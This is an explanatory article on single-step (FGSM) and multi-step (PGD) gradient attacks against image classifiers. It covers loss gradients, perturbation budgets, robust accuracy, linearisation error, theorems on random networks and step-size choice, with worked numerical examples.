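# Single-step versus multi-step gradient attacks on image classifiers

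## What is a gradient attack on an image classifier?

A gradient attack makes an image classifier fail by changing its input very slightly. The attacker computes how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, then shifts the pixels in the directions that raise the error. The altered image looks like the original to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported them for deep neural networks in 2013.

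The attacker can compute the directions once and take a single full-size step, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or recompute them after each of many small steps, as in projected gradient descent (PGD). The multi-step attack requires many times more computation, but on some networks it almost always succeeds where the single-step attack almost always fails.

### Scores, loss and gradient

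To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. Each number runs from 0 to 255 or, after division by 255, from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class. If the scores for K classes are z_1 to z_K, the softmax formula converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

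p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The loss measures how badly the classifier did on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. It is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% probability. After a faint pattern of noise is added, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% probability. The loss is about 0.09 on the original picture and at least 4.6 on the altered one, where at most 1% of the probability is left for "pig".

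The attacker computes that noise from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than choosing it at random. The gradient has one entry for each brightness value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that adversarial images fool networks far more often than random noise does, even when the random noise is much larger.

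Training a network also uses a gradient of the loss, but with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable internal numbers. Training changes the weights to lower the loss while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack changes the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. The same algorithm, backpropagation, computes both gradients, so the tools used to train a network can also be used to attack it.

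For the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the pixel gradient, with ∇ standing for "gradient with respect to the pixels":

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + (the sum, over every wrong class i, of p_i ∇z_i)

A step along this gradient lowers the correct class's score and raises the wrong classes' scores, with the largest increase for the most probable wrong class. When the network is extremely confident, p_y is nearly 1 and every coefficient in the formula is nearly 0, so the attacker has little signal to follow. At any confidence level, the gradient describes the loss exactly only at the image where the attacker computes it, and a single large step relies on that description holding some distance away.

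### The perturbation budget

The perturbation δ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the image. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of a different object. The standard limit is a perturbation budget ε, which requires every entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε. The permitted images then fill a box centred on the original, called an ℓ∞ ball. For small colour images the usual budget is 8/255, so each brightness value may change by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the full range. The result must also be a valid image, so a value of 252 can rise by only 3.

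Because the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can change every pixel by the maximum amount at once. Counting only whole brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values has 17 possible settings, so the number of images in the box has about 3,780 digits. That is too many to try, and random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who follows the gradient searches for such failures deliberately instead of sampling at random.

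Researchers pick ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Even well below that limit, the box is a fairly artificial convention, since a real attacker has no reason to stay inside it. Carlini and colleagues defend its use by arguing that a network that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although a network that withstands attacks inside the box may still fail outside it.

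In the standard white-box (full-access) setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture, all its weights and the details of any defence, and can therefore compute the exact gradient. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The attacker's goal may be a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Robustness measurements usually use untargeted attacks.

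### The attack as a maximisation problem

With these pieces in place, an attack on the image x is an attempt to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in the box.

The attacker wants a wrong label but raises the loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly, while the label jumps from one class to another and gives no gradient to follow. The two goals mostly coincide. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that p_y is below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher probability than the correct one. A loss below 0.69 means that p_y is above one half, so the label is certainly still right. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

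A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within the box, and no known method reliably finds the highest one in reasonable time. FGSM and PGD are both approximate methods that use the gradient to increase the loss.

The same problem also defines the main defence. Mądry and colleagues proposed choosing the weights θ to solve

minimise over θ: the average over images (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the box ].

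The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set out the resulting procedure, adversarial training, as a loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image, using the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, then start again with a new batch.

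Step 3 treats the worst perturbation, δ, as fixed during each update, even though δ depends on the weights being updated. The justification is Danskin's theorem from optimisation, which implies that the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall consistently during training.

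The approximation also matters because the worst perturbation in the box is at least as bad as the one the attack finds. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. If the attack in step 2 is weak, training can lower that bound a long way while much worse perturbations remain in the box.

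### Robust accuracy and attack success

A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its true robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the box. True robust accuracy is intractable to compute in general, even for very small networks, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images still classified correctly afterwards. A reported robust accuracy is therefore always specific to a named attack, and a stronger attack gives a lower figure.

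Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is only an upper bound on the true value, because a different attack might find label-changing perturbations that this one missed. The overestimate can be large. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that run without hand tuning, and applied it to more than 50 published defences. In all but one case, a version of it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%.

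AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, one of the top CIFAR-10 entries scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack better suited to that network. Another entry drops from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Researchers can sometimes prove that no perturbation in the box changes an image's label, which gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, so the network's robust accuracy is known exactly. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.4 points. However, that network classifies only 44.73% of clean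 images correctly. For the larger and more accurate networks on the leaderboard, attacks are the practical way to measure robust accuracy.

Some papers instead report attack success, usually as the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the network misclassify. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses a success rate because robust accuracy also depends on how accurate the network was before the attack. When clean accuracy is 100%, attack success is 100% minus robust accuracy. Otherwise, it is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. For example, a network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy has lost 41.5 points out of 87.3, an attack success of about 48%.

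### Datasets, and two kinds of network

Most experiments on gradient attacks use one of three image collections:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes; the budget is often as large as 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.
- CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, usually with a budget of 8/255.
- ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual budget is 4/255.

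An ordinary network is trained only on clean images, while an adversarially trained network goes through the loop described above. In the 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM. Their adversarially trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy, 95.6% under FGSM, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the ordinary network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The leading entry, which used 300 million extra synthetic training images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

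That leader is well above the average. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design.

Comparisons of attacks reveal more on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Almost any competent multi-step attack defeats an ordinary network. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of only three steps per image on an undefended ImageNet network at 4/255. Once robust accuracy is near zero, a stronger attack can barely lower it, whereas adversarially trained networks keep enough accuracy under attack for differences between attacks to be measured.

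### Counting the cost in gradients

A fair comparison of attacks also needs a common measure of computation. The natural unit is one gradient computation, which takes one forward pass through the network (from the image to the loss) and one backward pass (from the loss to the pixels). An attack with T steps therefore takes T forward passes and T backward passes. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) uses the same measure. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps, and a random restart means running the attack again from another random point in the box and keeping the best result.

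| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 10,000 |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 200,000 |
| PGD-20 with 10 restarts | 200 | 2,000,000 |

Counting gradients is only a rough measure of computation. A gradient takes longer to compute on a large network than on a small one, and the count omits the extra forward pass needed to check the final label. The figures are also upper limits, because a program that stops at the first wrong label computes fewer gradients on easy images. These faults are minor when comparing attacks on a single network, and the count makes it possible to compare the effectiveness of 200 gradients used in one long run with that of 200 split across many short ones.

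Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training because it generates a new attack on every image each time the image is used. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against a 7-step attack, so each weight update needed about eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Training against a single-step attack needs two, and this fourfold reduction is the main reason to use it.

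## How does a single-step attack work, and when is one step enough?

A single-step attack uses one gradient to build a linear approximation of the loss, then moves to the point in the box of allowed images where that approximation is highest. One step is enough when the approximation stays accurate across the box, or when the image is so close to a region the classifier mislabels that even an inaccurate step reaches it.

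### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image, with entries g_1 to g_n for its n brightness values. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_nδ_n

L(x) is fixed, so the attacker wants the largest possible g·δ. Each term contains a single entry of δ, and the budget limits each entry separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε. If g_i is negative, it is δ_i = −ε. In both cases the term equals ε|g_i|, which gives

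δ = ε · sign(g)

predicted gain in loss = ε (|g_1| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖g‖₁

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method. After the step, the attacker clips any brightness value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value.

Suppose an image has only three values, with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.001) and ε = 0.03. The step is (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03), and the predicted gain is 0.015 + 0.006 + 0.00003, or about 0.021. The third value moves as far as the first, although it contributes almost nothing, because the box limits each value separately. If the limit were instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), a larger change to one value would leave less room for the others, and the best step would be proportional to g.

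### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b from an image of 3,072 values, and the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + exp(−score)). If every weight is +0.05 or −0.05 and the score is 3, the correct class has a probability of 95%. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can move the score by at most 0.0016 by changing one value. Changing all 3,072 by the full amount in the worst direction lowers the score by 4.8, to −1.8, and the probability of the correct class falls to 14%. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by only 0.09.

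With n inputs and an average weight size of a, the score moves by ε·a·n. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that this movement grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. Larger models usually have smaller weights, which weakens the effect, but even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the movement still grows in proportion to √n.

FGSM with a budget of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For such a classifier, FGSM finds the true worst case. If m is the classifier's score, signed so that positive values favour the correct class, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), which rises as m falls. FGSM lowers m by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector, and this is the largest drop possible when each pixel can change by at most ε. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁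 − m)). Further steps cannot increase it, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that PGD on a linear model therefore reduces to FGSM.

With K > 2 classes, FGSM can miss the best perturbation even on a linear classifier, because the loss gradient mixes the gradients of all the wrong classes. The attacker can instead take one step for each wrong class i, choosing the signs that most increase z_i − z_y, the score of class i minus the score of the correct class. This difference is linear, so K − 1 steps are enough to determine whether any image in the box is misclassified.

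### Other single-step attacks

To push an image towards a chosen class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and steps so as to lower it:

x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

Kurakin and colleagues set t to either a random class or the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The least likely class is almost never the right one, so targeting it does not require the true label.

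A single step can also make a network give a chosen label to an image of pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network by taking one gradient step towards each class. The step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Before the step, the network already gave a confident label to 93.4% of the noise images, and about half of those labels were "frog", which explains much of the frog result.

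Another variant adds random noise before the step. *SORA* (2026), a paper on single-step training, describes the version that Wong and colleagues introduced in 2020:

1. Add to each brightness value a random amount between −8/255 and +8/255.
2. Compute the gradient at this noisy image.
3. Move each value by 10/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Cut every total change back to at most 8/255.

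Suppose the gradient is positive for some value. With probability 10/16, the noise for that value is above −2/255, and the step takes the value to the upper limit. Otherwise, the value ends between 2/255 and 8/255 above its original brightness. The average change is 6.9/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. The noise therefore reduces the predicted gain, but each run gives a different perturbation, and the attack still computes only one gradient.

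### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are too linear, and that this makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. Designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because training then works better. Common examples are the ReLU, which outputs max(0, t) for an input t, and the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions. If the whole network also behaves almost linearly, small changes to the input add up much as they do in a linear classifier.

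FGSM's success was evidence for this view, since an attack derived from a straight-line prediction fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of MNIST images. When a picture of a 4 was moved along the FGSM direction, the network's ten class scores also followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels covered wide continuous stretches of the line rather than isolated pockets.

When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network's agreement with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly non-linear because its units respond only near particular points, was 54.3%. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images, but its non-linearity kept its average confidence in those mistakes to 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. Goodfellow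 and colleagues could not train deeper RBF networks well. They also accepted that linearity did not explain every mistake.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is linear within each of a vast number of regions, and its gradient changes abruptly at the borders between them. Their algorithm finds every border that a straight line between two images crosses. They found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more borders than a line in a random direction. They concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

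Their result shows that a single linear piece does not cover the whole step. However, a line with many slight bends can stay close to a straight one, so the number of borders does not determine how wrong the prediction is at the end of the step. The size of that error matters more to the attacker than the number of bends.

### The linearisation error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a measure of this error, the largest gap anywhere in the box between the true loss and the straight-line prediction:

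γ = the maximum of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| over all δ in the box

By this definition, the true loss at any point in the box is within γ of its prediction. The prediction is never higher than L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, so no perturbation can raise the loss above

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ

FGSM goes to the point with the highest prediction, where the true loss is at least

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ

These two values differ by 2γ, so any number of further steps can add at most 2γ to the loss FGSM reaches. For example, if L(x) = 0.20, ε‖g‖₁ = 1.50 and γ = 0.10, FGSM reaches a loss of at least 1.60, and no attack within the box can exceed 1.80.

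The same bounds can sometimes show whether an attack succeeds. With ten classes, every attack fails if the upper bound is below 0.69, and FGSM succeeds if the lower bound is above 2.30. In practice γ is not known exactly, because finding it requires another maximisation over the box. Qin and colleagues estimated it with a 50-step search, which can miss the largest gap.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimate was about 0.1 for networks trained against attacks of four or more steps, so further steps could add only about 0.2 to the loss. For networks trained against one or two steps, the estimate was about 10, so further steps could add about 20. That is far more than a misclassification requires, so when a single-step attack fails on these networks, the bound can't rule out that a multi-step attack would succeed.

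A small γ is enough for FGSM to work well, but it isn't necessary. The loss of the linear 3-versus-7 classifier is curved, so its γ is above zero, yet FGSM finds the exact maximum because no entry of the gradient changes sign inside the box. Whenever the signs stay fixed like this, moving any input value in its FGSM direction raises the loss, whatever the other values are, so the loss is highest at the FGSM corner of the box.

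Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used a measure closer to this condition. Their gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In their experiments it was about 0.95 while single-step training still worked. If the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated normal variables, a cosine of 0.95 means that about 90% of the signs agree. The measure requires only two gradients, but it compares the image with just one random point and can miss a sharp change elsewhere in the box.

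### Why small budgets and smooth losses help

For a smooth loss, the predicted gain is proportional to the budget ε, while the prediction's error is roughly proportional to ε². Suppose that at 8/255 the predicted gain is 1.6 and the error is 0.4, or 25% of the gain. At 4/255 the gain halves to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.1, or 12.5%. At 16/255 the gain is 3.2 and the error is 1.6, or 50%. The error at a given budget depends on the loss's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes from point to point. A single step remains reliable at larger budgets when the loss curves less.

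Kurakin and colleagues report that FGSM caused an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet at all budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so it includes at least as many damaging ones, but a longer single step was little better at finding them.

A ReLU network has no curvature inside its linear regions and abrupt changes of gradient between them, so the ε² rule does not apply to it directly. A more general inequality covers both kinds of network:

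error of the prediction ≤ (length of the step) × (largest change in the gradient within that distance)

A single step is therefore reliable if all the jumps in the gradient together amount to little compared with the gradient itself.

### Theorems about random networks

Mathematicians have proved that in networks with random weights, as they are before training, the gradient changes little enough for one step to work. The theorems concern a network with one output f(x), whose sign gives the label. The size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length rather than the largest change to a pixel, and the attack is a gradient step, η∇f(x), without the sign function.

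The linear case shows why a short step is enough. Let f(x) = w·x, where w points in a random direction in d dimensions. When d is large, w is almost perpendicular to x, so |f(x)| is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step along w changes f by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so a step of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of f. For an image of 3,072 values, that is about 1.8% of ‖x‖.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that random ReLU networks have adversarial examples at about this distance if each layer is much narrower than the one before. The proof shows that the gradient stays large everywhere near the image, so an attacker who follows it in many small steps is almost certain to succeed. It does not show that the gradient keeps its direction, so the theorem does not cover a single large step.

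Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer. Scaling the image so that ‖x‖ = √d, they proved three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output |f(x)| is no larger than a constant.
- The length of the gradient is at least a constant.
- The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

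The first two facts mean that a step of constant length would flip the sign if the slope stayed the same, and the third ensures that the slope is nearly constant. In their simulations, with more than 50 inputs and more than 50 hidden units, a single step flipped the sign at every point they sampled. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

Later work extended the single-step result to other networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved it for networks with any fixed number of layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving near-linearity only along the gradient's direction, which is all a single step requires. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional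 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the result for convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

| Theorem | Random network | Attack | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Many small steps | Each layer much narrower than the last |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | One step | Width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more hidden units than inputs |
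| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | One step | No layer extremely narrow compared with the widest |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | One step | Random Gaussian weights; no upper limit on width |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | One step | Smooth activation, not ReLU; limited growth in width between layers |

The restriction on depth is partly unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, so no nearby point has a different label.

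Training changes the weights, so these theorems may not apply to a trained network. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the single-step result to trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, provided the weights barely change during training. Under that condition, the attack succeeds whichever training algorithm is used, including adversarial training.

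The condition is very strict. The theorem requires at least d^2.4 hidden units, about 230 million for a CIFAR-10 image. Each unit's weight vector has an initial length of about 55 and may move by only a constant divided by the square root of the number of units, which is less than 0.0001 if the constant is 1. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values. Adversarial training can move the weights far enough that a single-step attack fails, but Bubeck and colleagues point out that the resulting networks can still be vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

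## How does a multi-step attack work?

A multi-step attack takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Each step is a smaller fast gradient sign step, so the attacker assumes that the loss is linear only within a small distance α of the current image rather than across the whole box. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD).

### The algorithm

To attack an image x with the correct label y, the attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps k. The attack then runs as follows:

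1. Copy x to a working image x′. For a random start, add to each brightness value of x′ a random amount between −ε and +ε, and cut any invalid value back to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′.
3. Add α to every value with a positive gradient entry, and subtract α from every value with a negative one.
4. If a value now differs from its original by more than ε, move it back to the nearest limit.
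5. If a value is now below 0 or above 255, set it to 0 or 255.
6. Return to line 2 until the attack has taken k steps, then output x′.

Lines 2 to 5 amount to one formula:

x′ ← Clip( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

Suppose a value started at 100 and has reached 107, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If its gradient entry is positive, line 3 raises it to 109 and line 4 brings it back to 108.

"Projected" refers to the clipping. Projecting a point means moving it to the nearest allowed point, which in a box means adjusting each value separately. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two clippings together are exactly a projection onto the valid images in the box. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out that "descent" is a misnomer, because the attack increases the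 loss. The name makes sense only if the attack is seen as descending on the negative of the loss.

The sign function makes the step size easier to choose, which is why Mądry and colleagues used it. The size of the raw gradient varies enormously between images and is close to zero when the network is very confident. With the sign function, every value with a non-zero gradient entry moves by exactly α, so the attacker knows in advance how far k steps can move it.

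Short steps also make the straight-line prediction more accurate, because the error for a smooth loss is roughly proportional to the square of the step length. If one step of 8/255 has an error of 0.4, four steps of 2/255 cover the same distance with a total error of about 0.1. The attacker can also change direction between steps.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the repeated step under the name "basic iterative method". The attack starts from the original image, without random noise, and changes each value by one brightness level per step (α = 1). The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 levels, 10 for 8 and 20 for 16. This rule of thumb allowed the attack to reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable on 50,000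 ImageNet images.

The same paper describes a targeted version, in which the attacker takes repeated steps towards the least likely class. The aim is to produce more striking mistakes than an untargeted attack, which on ImageNet may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report that the network misclassified more than 99% of the resulting images.

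In 2017 Mądry and colleagues recognised that the basic iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation algorithm. They ran it from random points in the box to explore more of the loss, which has many local maxima. In adversarial training they used only one random start each time an image came up, because the image would get a new one the next time.

Researchers still use the names differently. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library in which PGD has the same settings as the basic iterative method, plus a switch for the random start. Many papers call the version without a random start I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM.

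Recent papers use the same update. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to models that take both a picture and a text prompt, changing only the picture. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses it with a random start and both clippings on small networks that classify pictures of clothing.

### A two-pixel example

This example is an invented illustration, with a loss simple enough to work out by hand. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels of an image, measured in units of the budget, so that the box is the square from −1 to 1 in each direction. The loss and its gradient are

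L(u, v) = u + 0.5v − 2uv

∇L = (1 − 2v, 0.5 − 2u)

The attack starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The straight-line prediction of the loss at that corner is 1.5, but the true loss is −0.5, which is lower than at the start.

PGD with α = 0.4 begins in the same direction but stops earlier to compute a new gradient:

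| Step | Gradient before the step | Direction of u, v | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | up, up | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.3) | up, down | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1.1) | up, down | (1, −0.4) | 1.6 |
| 4 | (1.8, −1.5) | up, down | (1, −0.8) | 2.2 |
| 5 | (2.6, −1.5) | up, down | (1, −1) | 2.5 |

Clipping holds u at 1 from the third step on and stops v at −1 in the fifth. The final loss of 2.5 is the highest in the square.

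The second step moves v in the opposite direction from the first because u has changed. The slope of the loss in v is 0.5 − 2u, which is positive when u is below 0.25 and negative when u is above it. The first step takes u to 0.4, where raising v lowers the loss. An attacker with only the first gradient could not have known this, because that gradient gives the slope in v at u = 0 but not how the slope changes with u. In a real network, too, the best direction to change one pixel can depend on the changes already made to others.

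The square has a second local maximum at (−1, 1), where the loss is 1.5. Moving either pixel away from that corner lowers the loss, so an attack that reaches it stays there. For example, an attack starting at (−0.5, 0.6) with α = 0.4 moves to (−0.9, 1) and then to (−1, 1). With very small steps, every start above the line v = u + 0.25 leads to this lower maximum, and those starts make up 38% of the square. Attackers use random restarts to reduce the risk that every run ends at a lower maximum like this one.

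The loss along the straight line between the two maxima is highest at the ends and dips in the middle. Mądry and colleagues found the same shape between local maxima on real networks, although in those networks the loss everywhere on the line stayed well above the loss at a random point in the box.

### Choosing the step size

A value can move at most kα in k steps of size α. If the attack starts at the original image, kα must be at least ε for a value to reach the edge of the box. After a random start, a value may begin near one edge and need to reach the other, up to 2ε away. For this reason, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) sets α to ε/40 in a 40-step attack without a random start and to 2ε/40 in one with it.

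These are minimum values, and they leave no room for changes of direction. In the two-pixel example, five steps of 0.2 have a total length equal to the budget. The first two steps raise v to 0.4 and the other three lower it to −0.2, so the attack ends at (1, −0.2) with a loss of 1.3, about half the maximum. Dividing the same total into more steps helps only a little: even with infinitely many, the attack would end at (1, −0.5) with a loss of 1.75. Common settings allow more travel than the minimum, though by very different margins:

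| Attack | Random start | α | Steps | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 8 levels | No | ε/8 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | Yes | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | Yes | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, testing | Yes | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |

The MNIST setting is less restrictive than it looks because most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white and can change in only one direction, which makes their allowed range ε wide instead of 2ε. In Durgule's experiments, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which suggests that steps totalling 5ε were enough for those networks.

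A multi-step attack can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this with a small neural network that detects intrusions from network traffic records. Averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.30, the network's accuracy was 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under ten PGD steps of 0.01, so PGD did less damage. The average fell to 0.679 with steps of 0.05 and to 0.674 with steps of 0.10.

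PGD's small steps seem to be a simpler explanation than the clipping at small budgets, which Rajhans and Khawarev blame. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, so at the largest budget PGD could use only a third of what FGSM used. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting the step size α to the budget ε divided by the number of steps. That is the smallest step size that lets the attack reach the edge of the budget, and it works only if every step moves the value in the same direction.

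Steps that are too large bring back the problem with FGSM. If α is 2ε or more, every value with a non-zero gradient entry lands on an edge of the box at every step, so the attack only jumps from corner to corner. In the two-pixel example, steps of 2 lead from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the attack then alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The losses at those two corners are −0.5 and −3.5, both lower than at the start. Steps of 0.6 are also too large, since the attack then alternates between (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 0).

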